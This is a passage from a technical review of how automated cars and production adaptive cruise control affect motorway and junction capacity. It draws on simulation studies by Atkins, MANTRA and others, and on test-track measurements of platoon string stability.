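| 1.2 s | −0.1% | −3.1% | −7.1% | −10.9% |
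| 0.9 s | +1.0% | +2.2% | +3.5% | +5.5% |
| 0.7 s | +5.4% | +10.6% | +17.9% | +25.1% |
| 0.5 s | +10.8% | +20.4% | +29.9% | +44.1% |

Automated cars with the same 0.9-second gap as ordinary cars still raised capacity slightly, presumably because Atkins assumed that automated cars hold a steadier speed than human drivers. That assumption raises the simulated capacity for every profile, including the cautious ones.

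The choice of 0.9 seconds for ordinary drivers, by contrast, makes the losses look larger, because it is just below the range of one to two seconds given for human drivers in the first section. With the 1.2-second row as the baseline, a full fleet with 1.5-second gaps would lose 13% of capacity instead of 23%, and the most cautious fleet would lose 31% instead of 38%.

The simulated losses are also smaller than the capacity formula suggests. For the most cautious fleet, the formula gives a loss of 53% at 70 mph with cars 4.5 m long. One likely explanation is that ordinary cars only 0.9 seconds apart jam before they reach the very high flow that this gap would allow in theory, so there is less capacity to lose.

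Atkins varied settings such as gaps, standstill spacing and acceleration in these tests, but not response time. The simulated cars were cautious but not sluggish, so the table leaves out any extra harm from late reactions.

### Delay on a longer stretch of motorway

Atkins also built a 20 km motorway network with three junctions, loosely based on part of the M25 around London but with fewer lanes. About 14% of the vehicles were lorries. This time each simulation contained a mixture of automated vehicles, which Atkins chose to represent a plausible stage in their adoption. The Department for Transport summary gives the average delay per vehicle at peak times over ten runs of each scenario.

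| Automated share of all vehicles | Cautious vehicles, as a share of all vehicles | Average delay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 35.8 s | – |
| 25% | 2.5% | 36.2 s | +0.9% |
| 50% | 5% | 33.4 s | −6.8% |
| 75% | 7.5% | 29.8 s | −16.9% |
| 100% | 20% | 23.7 s | −33.8% |
| 100%, all assertive | 0% | 21.4 s | −40.3% |

(The second column includes vehicles that were only moderately cautious.)

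The increase at 25% is a third of a second per vehicle, which is small enough that it could easily be chance. The average journey time on one of the main routes fell by 0.2% in the same runs. Some readers have nevertheless concluded from the increase that early automation makes congestion worse, and Atkins itself attributed it partly to cautious vehicles.

The scenario is also a weak test of cautious driving, because only one vehicle in forty was cautious. Four in five of the automated vehicles had only "driver assistance", which Atkins modelled as smoother control of the throttle. Production ACC has tended to amplify speed changes, so the scenario probably overstates how well the cars people were buying would perform. The two-lane test is more informative about a fleet of cautious cars. In that test, a 25% share with the longest gap reduced capacity by almost 12%.

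The percentage changes in delay also amount to only seconds per vehicle. The 34% reduction with a fully automated fleet saves each vehicle 12 seconds. In the off-peak simulations, the average delay was only about 18 seconds to begin with, and automating a quarter of vehicles reduced it by 0.3 seconds.

### Why the benefits arrive late

Atkins concluded that major benefits might need a penetration rate of 50% to 75%. The earlier studies it reviewed gave thresholds of 40% and 75%. Such a threshold comes partly from arithmetic and partly from the scenario, although it is often presented as a basic property of automated traffic.

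Averaging headways, as in the first section, reproduces the rest of the capacity table from its last column to within three percentage points. It also explains why the effect of each additional automated car changes as their share of traffic grows. Cautious cars, with 2.1-second gaps, reduce capacity most per car when there are few of them. The first quarter of the fleet removes 11.7% of the original capacity, and the last quarter removes another 6.7%. Assertive cars, with 0.5-second gaps, add the most per car when there are already many, with the first quarter adding 10.8% and the last 14.2%.

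If each automated car takes up more road than the car it replaces, adding more of them reduces capacity further. The loss can become a gain only if automated cars behave differently around one another, or if later automated cars are better than earlier ones.

Two of Atkins's assumptions delayed the benefits of automation. First, an assertive car used its short gap only when the vehicle ahead was also automated, and otherwise followed like an ordinary car. If the vehicles are randomly mixed, the chance that two successive vehicles are both automated is the square of the penetration rate. That chance is 6% when a quarter of vehicles are automated, 25% when half are and 56% when three-quarters are. Second, the share of fully automated, assertive vehicles rose from zero in the first scenario to only 20% of the fleet in the fourth. The benefits would have come sooner if the first automated cars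 had been assertive.

Dutch researchers also found a late benefit in a 2017 simulation. Low levels of automation in mixed traffic at first slightly reduced flow and capacity, and traffic improved only at penetration rates above 70%. The researchers calibrated and validated their model with measured traffic data, so their result is better evidence than the British scenario for a loss during the transition.

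They also found that the capacity drop was slightly larger with automated cars present. Even a small increase in the drop can matter on a busy road. In the first section's example, a drop of 12% instead of 10% would make the queue grow by almost 120 vehicles an hour instead of about 70.

### Fast and slow responses

Two sets of simulations show that the effect of automated cars on traffic depends heavily on their response time. *Influence of connected and autonomous vehicles on traffic flow stability and throughput* (Talebpour and Mahmassani, 2016) used separate following models for human drivers, human drivers who receive information by radio, and automated cars. Both technologies made mixed traffic more string stable. Automation prevented waves from spreading better than radio alone, which makes sense if software acts on what it detects sooner than a person does.

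In simulations by Talebpour and Mahmassani, throughput rose steadily as the share of equipped vehicles grew. The scatter in flow at a given density also increased until half the vehicles were equipped, and then decreased. A road operator could therefore see flow that is higher on average but less reliable.

*Freeway Operations in the Era of Automated Vehicles* (2021), a thesis from Florida Atlantic University, assumed that cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC) had long reaction times and limited sensor range, as production systems do. On a single-lane road, traffic became less stable as more cars used ACC, and small changes in speed could grow into stop-and-go waves at bottlenecks.

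The two results are compatible because adding more automated cars strengthens whichever effect their response time produces. The thesis's simulated cars are closer to those on sale, while Talebpour and Mahmassani's are closer to what good engineering could achieve. Each car model's measured response time is more useful to a regulator or road operator than the number of automated cars.

### ACC compared with cooperative ACC

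Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) avoids some of the delay by receiving data by radio from other vehicles. Shladover, Su and Lu (2012) made the best-known comparison of CACC with ordinary ACC. They used the gap settings that members of the public had chosen when driving equipped cars in a field experiment, rather than guessing them. Elmorshedy reports that the ACC settings ranged from 1.1 to 2.2 seconds.

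With these settings, ACC barely changed lane capacity, whatever share of cars used it. But *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that a lane full of CACC cars carried about 4,000 vehicles an hour. That is one car every 0.9 seconds, or a gap of roughly 0.7 seconds between one car and the next. Drivers accepted much shorter gaps when the radio link let their car respond sooner.

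The gain is again small until many cars have CACC, because a CACC car can follow closely only when the car in front is also equipped. As a rough calculation, suppose a lane carries 2,000 vehicles an hour without CACC, and that headways fall from 1.8 to 0.9 seconds only where one equipped car follows another. If 20% of cars have CACC, only 4% of pairs consist of two equipped cars, and capacity rises by 2%. It rises by 14% when half of cars have CACC, and by 47% when 80% do. Fitting ordinary cars with a simple radio transmitter would produce the gain sooner, since CACC cars could then follow them closely too.

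Very few drivers can buy CACC, so these figures are a poor guide to present traffic. They are more useful as a measure of what drivers lose when makers sell automation without radio links. They also somewhat overstate the benefits of CACC. When a situation requires harder braking or acceleration than CACC can provide, the car must drop back to ordinary ACC or hand control to the driver. Many simulations omit this switch, which is most likely near a bottleneck.

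### Simulations that find a benefit from ordinary ACC

Heaslip, Goodall and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Capacity Changes Due to Automated Vehicles on Interstate Corridors*, found that an all-ACC fleet raised the capacity of a basic motorway segment by 28% and an all-CACC fleet raised it by 92%. They ran the simulations for the state of Virginia in VISSIM, the same software Atkins had used to find capacity losses of up to 38%.

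Whether ordinary ACC increases capacity in such a simulation depends largely on whether the researcher expects owners to choose a short gap or a long one. A 28% gain in capacity means that the average headway fell by 22%, so the Virginia team's ACC cars must have followed more closely than the simulated human drivers. Atkins found a similar gain, 25%, when automated cars kept a 0.7-second gap and human drivers kept 0.9 seconds.

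When Heaslip and colleagues simulated congested parts of Interstate 95, traffic with ACC cars was in some scenarios slower than traffic with none, although the same cars had looked like a clear improvement on a test segment. The short gaps between cars caused frequent stop-and-go driving. CACC reduced this problem because the cars could communicate.

ACC can also help where human drivers perform badly. At a sag, where a descent changes to a climb, drivers often fail to press the accelerator enough as the climb begins, and the cars behind them bunch up. Software that corrects for the slope avoids this mistake. Goñi-Ros, Schakel and colleagues (2019), in *Using advanced adaptive cruise control systems to reduce congestion at sags*, found in simulation that advanced ACC reduced this congestion, which disappeared once at least 75% of cars had the system. The result applies to advanced systems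 at one kind of bottleneck.

### Stable cars that still reduce capacity

The physicist Boris Kerner has argued since the early 2000s that even string-stable ACC can make traffic worse. In his 2003 simulations, described in *Control of Spatial-Temporal Congested Traffic Patterns at Highway Bottlenecks*, ACC cars with high enough gains weakened the moving jams upstream of a slip road. With enough of these cars, no new moving jams formed. But as the share of ACC cars increased, the flow out of the congestion fell continuously and journeys took longer.

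In *Failure of classical traffic flow theories* (2016), Kerner simulated ACC cars with a time gap of 1.1 seconds and a free speed of 30 m/s, allowing 7.5 m for car length and jam spacing. A lane of such cars could in principle carry 2,667 vehicles an hour, well above the flow at which his mixed traffic broke down. Some combinations of gains improved the traffic and others made it worse, although all of them were string stable and, by the reasoning in the previous sections, should have helped.

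Most simulations give human drivers one preferred gap at each speed. Kerner's explanation depends on a different model, in which drivers in dense traffic accept a range of gaps and concentrate on matching the speed of the car ahead. If another car merges a little too close in front, such a driver may hardly react, but an ACC car brakes to restore its target gap, and near a slip road it has to do so repeatedly. *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020), a later review by Kerner, concludes that classical ACC can trigger a breakdown and reduce the capacity of a bottleneck in this way.

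Kerner's theory of traffic remains disputed, and these three works aren't independent confirmation, since they come from one author using one family of models. It is harder to dismiss the narrower point that a car could meet the test for string stability and still handle lane changes badly. String stability describes how a platoon passes on a disturbance from its leader, but on a busy motorway lane changes also create disturbances within the platoon.

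### How far to trust the numbers

In a simulation, Atkins could change the time gap of every automated car and keep the road, the demand and the other drivers the same, which nobody could do on the M25. The finding that long gaps reduce capacity on a full road is therefore secure. It also agrees with the formula and does not depend on the details of VISSIM. Forecasts of the delay on a particular motorway in a particular year are much less reliable, because they also require guesses about what manufacturers will sell and which settings drivers will use.

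Engineers usually adjust a traffic simulation until its flows and journey times match measured ones. Several combinations of gap, acceleration and lane-changing behaviour can produce the same flow, so a good match does not prove that the model represents driving behaviour correctly. Atkins acknowledged that users of such software rarely check the spacing between individual vehicles. This hardly matters for most road schemes, but it matters a great deal in studies of automated cars because they change that spacing.

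Models of ACC also have faults. The one in the Florida thesis was designed for higher speeds and could not reproduce rapid braking to low speed or to a stop, so it was least accurate in the stop-and-go traffic that the thesis studied. Another widely used ACC model, which its developers had fitted to data from real cars, produced a higher flow out of a bottleneck when drivers chose a longer gap. Researchers who examined this result could not explain it. Parameters measured on real cars are better than invented ones, but they do not correct a model that misrepresents how cars behave in a queue.

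Crashes are the largest omission. VISSIM does not normally simulate driver error, and neither the British nor the Virginian study counted the congestion that follows a collision. The results therefore include the road space that cautious cars take up with their long gaps, but not the benefit of any crashes that those gaps might prevent.

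## Simulations of merges, lane choice and traffic lights

An automated car that keeps a short gap and damps every speed change can still waste road space when it pulls away from a traffic light, joins a motorway or chooses a lane. Researchers have studied these manoeuvres less than steady car-following, and most of the evidence comes from simulation.

### How a queue clears on green

Saturation flow is the rate at which queued cars cross the stop line once the light is green and they are moving. Electronic Design's *Autonomous vehicles seem poor alternative to public transportation* gives a theoretical maximum of 1,900 vehicles per hour per lane, or one car every 1.9 seconds. The capacity formula gives the same headway for cars that keep a 1.2-second gap, take up 7 m each and cross the line at 36 km/h.

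A lane at a traffic light has a green signal for only part of each hour, and the first driver needs a moment to react. With 30 seconds of green every minute and 3 seconds lost at the start, about 14 cars get through on each green, or roughly 850 an hour. If the first car takes one second longer to start on every green, about 30 fewer cars get through each hour, a drop of 4%.

Gentle acceleration can do more damage because the cars behind have to copy it. If those cars cross the line at 18 km/h instead of 36, each takes 1.4 seconds instead of 0.7 to cover its 7 m, and the headway rises to 2.6 seconds. The saturation flow is 27% lower until the queue picks up speed, even if only the first car is automated. If a quarter of cars are automated and randomly mixed with the rest, at least one of the first four in the queue is automated in 68% of cycles.

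### Cars that accelerate like trains

People who hope to read or work in an automated car may want it to ride as smoothly as a train. Scott Le Vine, Alireza Zolfaghari and John Polak (2015) simulated the effect on traffic in *Autonomous cars: The tension between occupant experience and intersection capacity*. They modelled a four-way urban junction where 25% of the cars were automated, and limited those cars to the acceleration and braking of either light rail or high-speed rail. They also varied settings such as following distance and the length of the yellow light. In all they compared 16 scenarios with traffic made up only of human drivers, and ran each simulated hour 100 times. New Atlas' *The pros and cons of a driverless future* reports the results:

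| Comfort limit for the automated cars | Loss of junction capacity | Increase in delay |
|---|---|---|
| Light rail | 4% to 21% | 4% to 50% |
| High-speed rail | 18% to 53% | 36% to nearly 2,000% |

(The Department for Transport's evidence review gives 21% to 54% for the capacity loss with high-speed-rail comfort.)

Every scenario was worse than human driving. The largest loss is far more than the automated cars, a quarter of the traffic, could cause by themselves. If the human drivers had kept their usual headways, each automated car would have needed about five and a half times as much green time as a human driver. More likely, the human drivers stuck behind the automated cars also crossed slowly.

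Delay rises much faster than capacity falls because a busy junction has little spare capacity. Suppose 800 cars an hour arrive at the lane that can pass 850. If its capacity falls by 21%, to about 670, the queue grows by nearly 130 cars in an hour, and the last driver to arrive waits more than 11 minutes. At a quiet junction, the same loss would add only a few seconds. The 2,000% figure therefore depends heavily on how much traffic the researchers assumed.

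Trains are also a demanding standard for comfort, because their passengers stand and walk about while people in cars sit belted in. Few owners would choose a car that accelerates as gently as a high-speed train. The Department for Transport review treats the result as a worst case for this reason, and because the simulated cars had no radio links. The light-rail results are a better guide to what a maker concerned with comfort might sell, and even those include losses of up to a fifth when only a minority of cars are automated.

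Less extreme settings do less harm. In a bachelor's thesis, *The Impact of the Self-Driving Car on Urban Traffic Capacity*, Bruijl (2019) simulated six types of automated car, from very cautious to aggressive. Depending on the type, capacity changed by −19% to +32% at a junction with traffic lights and by −3.1% to +27% at a roundabout. The most cautious type increased delay by more than 20%, while the other five increased it by less than 5% or reduced it. The time-gap setting affected delay most. Acceleration from a standstill had a smaller effect, possibly because Bruijl did not test acceleration as gentle as a train's. The simulations also left out cyclists and pedestrians, and treated each junction separately from the network around it.

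Automated cars could in principle clear a queue faster than human drivers do. Human drivers pull away at headways that may be unsafely short, but they react slowly, so an automated car that left a longer gap could match them by responding faster. The Department for Transport review describes simulations in which a queue made up entirely of automated cars, all driving defensively, cleared faster than a queue of human drivers, but a single slow human driver could undo the gain.

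Another remedy is to send cars the timing of the next light change. Researchers at NC State University modelled connected cars that use this information to adjust their speed and avoid stopping. A car still rolling when the light turns green crosses the line faster than one starting from rest. One study in the Department for Transport review found 13% less delay at a junction when vehicles received this information.

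### Finding a gap at a merge

A driver joining a motorway has to judge which gaps in the nearest lane are large enough to enter. Traffic engineers call this gap acceptance. Suppose 1,200 cars an hour pass at random in that lane, an average of one every three seconds. A driver who accepts any headway longer than 4 seconds has about 320 usable gaps an hour. An automated car that needs 6 seconds has about 160. If it reaches the end of the slip road without finding one, it has to slow down or stop, holding up the cars behind it. It then needs an even longer gap, because it has to join fast traffic from a low speed.

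Merging is so hard to automate that engineers have sometimes left it to human drivers. According to the Department for Transport review, automation covered 99% of the distance on a cross-country drive by the car-parts maker Delphi, but a person had to take over on motorway slip roads.

Automated cars already on the motorway can follow one another so closely that a human driver who arrives alongside cannot get in. Close following also leaves longer gaps between platoons, which can help drivers who have time to wait for one. It does most harm where the slip road is short or the lane is nearly full. Uniform speeds also make merging harder, because the gaps between cars open and close less often.

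### Warnings sent only to automated cars

The European research project MANTRA simulated a case in which automated cars blocked human drivers by changing lanes too soon. The national road authorities that funded it wanted to know whether a slow maintenance vehicle should broadcast its position. van der Tuin, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Impacts of automation functions on NRA policy targets*, modelled 6 km of motorway with two lanes in each direction. In one set of runs, a 150 m work zone moved along the right-hand lane at 15 km/h. In others, a winter maintenance truck travelled at 45 or 60 km/h.

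The slow vehicle sent out its position every second, but only automated cars could receive it. Within 500 m, they were more likely to receive the message the closer they got, and they moved to the other lane as soon as they did. Human drivers had no warning, and in early tests they got stuck behind the slow vehicle because a fast stream of automated cars was passing in the other lane.

The researchers tried to make room by having every warned car keep a headway of 5 seconds. This did not solve the problem, and in busier traffic it slowed everyone down. They argued that a 5-second gap is too short because a driver stuck behind a truck at 45 km/h needs 6.9 seconds to reach the 120 km/h of the next lane, even accelerating at 3 m/s². This overstates the difficulty, because the driver falls back only 72 m relative to the traffic in that lane while speeding up, and 5 seconds at 120 km/h is 167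 m. At half that acceleration, though, the driver falls back about 145 m, which leaves almost no margin.

The loss of capacity is a better explanation. A lane of cars 5 seconds apart carries only 720 vehicles an hour. The work-zone simulations used flows of 720 and 1,080 vehicles an hour, nearly all of which had to pass in one lane. The warning made little difference at the lower flow. One lane can carry the higher flow only if the average headway is 3.3 seconds or less. If human drivers keep 1.5 seconds and automated cars 5, the average exceeds that limit when slightly over half the cars are automated. In the simulations, travel times grew rapidly when more than 50% of cars were automated.

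Even without the long headways, early lane changes wasted road space. When a high share of cars were automated, the right-hand lane was mostly empty for 500 m before the work zone. This also happened when nearly every car was automated, so human drivers' lack of warning cannot have been the only cause. The software gave every car the same instruction at the same distance.

On average, traffic flowed best with no warning, when automated cars changed lane only after their own sensors detected slow traffic ahead, much as human drivers do. But travel times were fairly stable under every policy when the truck drove at 60 km/h in the right-hand lane. When the truck was in the left-hand lane, where drivers don't expect it, the warning helped automated cars but made human drivers wait longer to move over.

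van der Tuin and colleagues recommend warning both groups or neither, and giving different cars different advice. Roadside signs could do the first without any new equipment in human-driven cars.

### Why a weaving study found shorter journeys

A weaving section is a stretch of motorway where an entry slip road is soon followed by an exit, so joining and leaving traffic cross paths. Van der Tuin, Farah and Homem de Almeida Correia (2020) simulated such stretches in *Impact of Automated Highway Autopilot on the Performance and Safety of Weaving Sections*. They found that average travel times fell as the automated share grew, even when that share was low, and that human drivers benefited too. The pattern was the same at 55% and 80% of capacity, and with merging lanes of 300 m and 600 m.

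The simulated cars were unusually capable. They communicated, cooperated when changing lanes, predicted the traffic around them perfectly and kept a time gap of 0.6 seconds, below the 0.8-second minimum in the ISO standard for adaptive cruise control. Van der Tuin and colleagues expect the first automated cars to keep longer gaps than human drivers and warn that this could reverse the result.

The short gap can't explain the improvement, because the simulated human drivers kept an even shorter one of 0.5 seconds, a figure taken from helicopter footage of two Dutch weaving sections. Cooperation probably helped, and the speed settings may have too. Automated cars had target speeds of 118 to 122 km/h, while human drivers' preferred speeds ranged from 85 to 155 km/h. Removing the slowest drivers shortens the average journey time even on a fairly quiet road.

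The choice of human driver model also changed the result. In the wider MANTRA report, a small share of automated cars increased travel times when mixed with VISSIM's standard drivers, who follow 0.9 seconds behind the car ahead, but not when mixed with the closer-following Dutch drivers. The Dutch settings are better supported by evidence, at least for busy Dutch motorways, but the benefit still depends on automated cars that nobody can yet expect in ordinary traffic.

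### Selfish and altruistic lane choice

On a weaving section, a through driver in the lane beside the slip roads can stay there among the joining and leaving traffic or move to the next lane. Wang, He and Li (2026) studied this choice as a game in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*. They start from the Wardrop equilibrium, in which no single driver can save time by switching lanes. Such drivers are "selfish" only in that they ignore the delay they cause to others.

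The researchers gave each choice a penalty that rises with the traffic in the lane and with the conflicts between merging vehicles. They fitted the penalties to 415 simulation runs and checked them against 320 more. In every configuration they tested, selfish choices produced more total delay than the best possible split.

They then added "altruistic" automated cars, which a central controller assigns to lanes to reduce everyone's total delay. As the share of these cars grew, total delay stayed the same over long stretches and fell only when the share passed certain thresholds. Human drivers cause these plateaus. If an altruistic car stays in the busy lane, that lane becomes slightly less attractive, so a human driver moves out of it and the split between the lanes returns to what it was.

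The published cost formulas can be applied to an example in which one-sixth of the neighbouring traffic is joining, one-sixth is leaving and two-thirds is passing straight through in the other lane. If drivers are selfish, 75% of the through cars stay in the lane beside the slip roads, but total delay is lowest when 88% stay. Altruistic cars make no difference until they make up more than 75% of the through traffic in that lane. Even at the best split, total delay by the study's measure is only 2.6% lower than with selfish drivers.

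An automated car that chooses its lane selfishly is therefore no worse than the human driver it replaces, though it leaves some avoidable delay. The model applies to traffic that is flowing smoothly, and the researchers fitted it to simulated drivers rather than real ones. The gains from removing this delay could be larger once queues form, but the model cannot show by how much.

### How extra capacity can lengthen journeys

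The same conflict arises when drivers choose routes. Negar Mehr and Roberto Horowitz showed mathematically that replacing human-driven cars with automated ones can increase total delay on a road network because traffic reroutes, even if the automated cars use road space more efficiently.

In a small invented network, 4,000 cars travel from a suburb to a city each morning. The northern route is a narrow street followed by a wide road, and the southern route is a wide road followed by a narrow street. Each wide road always takes 45 minutes, while each narrow street takes one minute for every 100 cars using it. A motorway link joins the two narrow streets, so drivers can also take both streets and avoid the wide roads. With human drivers, the link takes one minute for every 50 cars using it.

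Now suppose automated cars follow so closely on the link that its capacity doubles, and it takes one minute for every 100 cars. Once nobody can save time by switching route, the result is:

| | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cars using the link | 1,000 | 1,667 |
| Time on the link | 20 min | 16.7 min |
| Time on each narrow street | 25 min | 28.3 min |
| Journey time by any route | 70 min | 73.3 min |

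The faster link attracts 667 more cars, and each of them now uses both narrow streets instead of one. Everyone's journey takes 3.3 minutes longer, which adds up to about 220 hours each morning.

The example depends on several assumptions. Every driver or navigation system must know the travel times and choose the fastest route for its own car. The number of trips must stay the same, and the link must feed streets that are already congested. Most importantly, the automated cars must increase capacity on the link but not on the narrow streets, as might happen if they can drive closer together on a motorway but not between traffic lights. If they also doubled capacity on the narrow streets, the journey would take 62 minutes, eight fewer than with human drivers.

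## Test-track experiments with production cruise control

Several teams have measured how production cars follow the vehicle ahead with adaptive cruise control (ACC) switched on, to replace the assumptions used in simulations. Most of the cars date from model years 2015 to 2019. At their shortest gap setting, nearly all of them amplified the speed changes of the vehicle ahead.

### Seven models from 2018

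Gunter and colleagues recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving with seven 2018 models from two makers. Four were from one maker (a full-size saloon, a compact saloon, a hybrid hatchback and a compact SUV), and their ACC worked only above 25 mph (40 km/h). The other three were SUVs from the second maker, and their ACC could bring the car to a stop.

Each car first followed a single leader on flat roads, while GPS receivers recorded its position to within about a quarter of a metre. The leader's driver changed speed with the cruise control buttons. In some runs the driver raised and lowered the speed in steps of 5 mph, holding each for a minute, which showed the gap the follower kept at a steady speed. In others the leader alternated between two speeds, or slowed by 6 to 20 mph for five seconds, then returned to 55 mph.

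The team then fitted the standard control law described earlier, with a sensor delay added, to the recordings. This left five unknowns: the two gains, the time gap, the jam spacing and the delay. A computer adjusted these until the simulated follower's speed matched the recorded speed as closely as possible. Such a search can get stuck on a poor fit, so the team ran it from 100 starting points for each car.

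The fitted values of *k*₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.064 per second squared, and those of *k*₂ from 0.10 to 0.29 per second. Time gaps ranged from 0.72 to 2.20 seconds and delays from 0.1 to 1.0 seconds. All seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings.

The tested cars were not close to being stable. Without delay, stability requires *k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* to be at least 2, and delay makes the requirement stricter. A hypothetical car with the highest fitted values of *k*₁, *k*₂ and *T* would reach only 1.6. At a 1.5-second gap, even the highest fitted *k*₂ is only about half of what the car would need.

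The law fitted some cars better than others. The hybrid hatchback braked well but accelerated weakly, and a law with the same gains for braking and accelerating cannot represent that. In the sudden slowdowns, the hatchback's simulated gap was wrong by more than 8 m. Conclusions from fitted models alone would be open to doubt, so the team also tested a real platoon.

### Seven identical cars behind one leader

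For this test, seven cars of the same common model, which had ACC as standard on every version, followed a leader in one lane on their shortest gap setting. The leader was a Ford Escape hybrid that the researchers had modified for computer control so that it could brake in a precise pattern. It slowed quickly from a steady 50 mph to 44 mph. Each follower slowed more than the car ahead, and the seventh dropped below 25 mph, where its ACC switched off and the driver took over.

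The 6 mph disturbance grew to 25 mph, according to the abstract of the original paper. The review by Korbmacher and colleagues says it grew to 19 mph, but the conclusion of the published paper describes growth "by an additional 19 mph", which makes 25 mph in total. This also matches the last car's fall from 50 mph to 25.

Over the seven followers, each car therefore slowed on average about 23% more than the one ahead of it, since (25/6)^(1/7) ≈ 1.23. The true figure is probably higher, because the last car might have slowed further if its ACC had stayed on.

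The fitted model had predicted a milder result. In a simulation of the same platoon, the seventh follower slowed only to about 31 mph, which corresponds to growth of roughly 18% per car. A model can thus match two-car recordings well and still understate what happens in a longer line, because a small error compounds at every car. (Among the seven models, this one had the best fit.)

It was not the worst amplifier in the group. In simulated platoons of the other models on their shortest setting, three models produced a collision at the seventh car. The simulations left out automatic emergency braking, so real cars might not have crashed.

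### Longer gaps and slower growth

*Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* describes similar experiments with four cars that Milanés and Shladover published in 2014, before the seven-car test. Several production ACC cars in a row could not keep the platoon string stable, even when the leader's speed varied only mildly. Milanés and Shladover also tried a cooperative controller, which links the cars by radio, and found that it could solve the problem.

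Most ACC systems offer several gap settings. In *Empirical study on car-following characteristics of commercial automated vehicles*, Shi and Li (2021) tested all four settings on a 2016 and a 2017 Lincoln MKZ. The two Lincolns followed a lead car with ACC on along a public road in Florida, while the lead car alternated between 50 and 55 mph, completing a cycle every 18 to 26 seconds. The table shows the average growth per car, calculated from the total growth over the two followers.

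| Gap setting | Fitted time gap | Growth in speed variation per car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 0.8 s | 14% to 25% |
| 2 | 1.2 s | 17% to 21% |
| 3 | 1.6 s | 10% to 20% |
| 4 (longest) | 2.2 s | 7% to 10% |

On the shortest setting, growth peaked at 25% per car, close to the 23% from the seven-car platoon, although the two figures come from different tests on different roads. This peak occurred at a period of 20 seconds, about what the stability theory predicts for a typical unstable controller. On the longest setting, the peak was at 26 seconds.

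Shi and Li estimated that these cars would need a gap of more than four seconds to become string stable. This is probably too pessimistic, because they used a simplified law with no speed-difference term. With the same *k*₁ of 0.1 and a *k*₂ of 0.2, the standard condition gives a gap of 2.9 seconds, which is still longer than any setting on the car.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran two larger tests. At AstaZero, a proving ground in Sweden, it drove five cars from four makers around a track resembling a rural road. According to Li and colleagues, the models were a Tesla Model 3, an Audi A6, a BMW X5 and a Mercedes A-Class, all from 2018 or 2019, and the speeds were roughly 50 to 100 km/h. The platoon was string unstable in every condition.

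The second test, reported in *Requiem*, took place in October 2019 at ZalaZONE in Hungary. Biagio Ciuffo and colleagues rented ten cars from model years 2016 to 2019: three Teslas, two Audis, a Mercedes, a Jaguar, a BMW, a Toyota and a Mazda. They kept speeds between 30 and 60 km/h to see how ACC behaves in a traffic jam.

On the first day the cars drove in a circle on a nearly flat area 300 m across. The leader, a small car under computer control, braked at 3 m/s² and then accelerated more gently back to its original speed. On the shortest gap setting, the speed drop typically more than doubled between the first follower and the last, growing by at least 8% per car. On the medium setting it stayed about the same, and on the longest it shrank by almost half.

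This is the clearest evidence that production cars can damp a disturbance, but it may not hold on a motorway. Gunter and colleagues tested cars at much higher speeds and found them unstable even on the longest setting. The gaps in the Hungarian tests were also unusually long. At 30 km/h, some cars kept gaps of more than two seconds on the shortest setting and more than four on the longest, partly because the distance cars keep even when stopped takes longer to cover at low speed.

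Growth on the shortest setting was slower than the 23% in the platoon of identical cars, which also fits the theory for a platoon of different models. But the tests also differed in speed, braking pattern and gap length, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of mixing models.

### Hills and bends

On the second day at ZalaZONE, the lead vehicle used ordinary cruise control to hold a constant speed around a course with slopes and curves. These, rather than deliberate braking, caused the disturbances.

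The instability was worst at the bottom of a descent, where the road began to climb, although the leader's speed hardly changed there. In one run at 30 km/h on the shortest gap setting, the first car in the platoon slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h. Speed changes grew along the platoon on every gap setting, but on the longest they grew less, and mostly among the first few cars.

Part of this growth came from how the cars responded to the slope, so it was not amplification in the strict sense. A poor response to hills would produce the same pattern even if each car copied its leader perfectly. The distinction matters to engineers because a car could pass a stability test on a flat track and still cause waves on a hilly motorway.

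One car, the Toyota RAV4, appeared to reduce speed changes on both tracks and at every setting. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that its place in the platoon could explain this, and that only further tests could confirm the result. If it holds, at least one carmaker was already selling a car in 2019 that reduced speed changes in the traffic behind it.

### How researchers measure response time

A car's response time is hard to read off a graph because its acceleration changes gradually and the recordings contain noise. The Joint Research Centre therefore used cross-correlation, which compares the speed difference between the two cars with the follower's acceleration. A computer shifts the acceleration record back in time in steps of a fraction of a second and calculates how closely the two curves match at each step. The shift that gives the best match is the response time. For example, if the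 speed difference peaks at 10.0 seconds and the acceleration at 11.2, the curves match best after a shift of 1.2 seconds.

At ZalaZONE, the team applied this to 340 stretches of driving. They discarded 152, mostly because the correlation between the two curves never reached 0.7. From the rest they concluded that 1 to 1.5 seconds is typical of production ACC. Korbmacher and colleagues report 1.7 to 2.5 seconds for the AstaZero cars. Li and colleagues report values from 0.6 to 3.7 seconds across all the Joint Research Centre's tests.

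These response times, measured by cross-correlation, include more than delay. Under the standard law, a car also responds to the gap error, which builds up only after a speed difference has lasted for a while, so its acceleration peaks later. The unstable controller used as the running example in the stability section has no delay, yet this method would give it a response time of about 1.6 seconds in an oscillation with a 21-second period. Stability requires a time gap of more than twice the delay, but a response time of 1.5 seconds does not therefore imply that the gap must be over 3 seconds.

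A long measured response time can therefore come from slow sensors and brakes or from a control law that responds weakly to speed differences. New software could fix the control law but perhaps not the slow hardware. The delays of up to one second that Gunter and colleagues fitted are a better guide to the hardware's limits, though they depend on the model being right. The measured response time also depends on how the lead vehicle is driven, which may partly explain why the Swedish and Hungarian figures differ.

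### A car that would not hold a steady speed

In the tests described so far, the disturbance always came from the leader or the road. In November 2023, a Joint Research Centre team drove three current cars with Level 2 systems for about 3,000 km in Germany and found that one of them created disturbances by itself. Donà, Mattas and colleagues report in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* that the driver noticed on the motorway that this car never settled behind the vehicle ahead. The team then had the leader hold a constant speed with cruise control, and recorded 40 stretches in which the follower still kept speeding up and slowing down.

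The oscillation was regular, with an average period of 27 seconds, and the car's speed swung by about 3.3 km/h above and below the average. The size of the swing did not depend on how fast the car was going. Such an oscillation is a failure of local stability, a more basic fault than string instability. The team did not identify the cause. Possible explanations include excessive gains combined with a long delay, or a fault in the software that operates the throttle and brakes.

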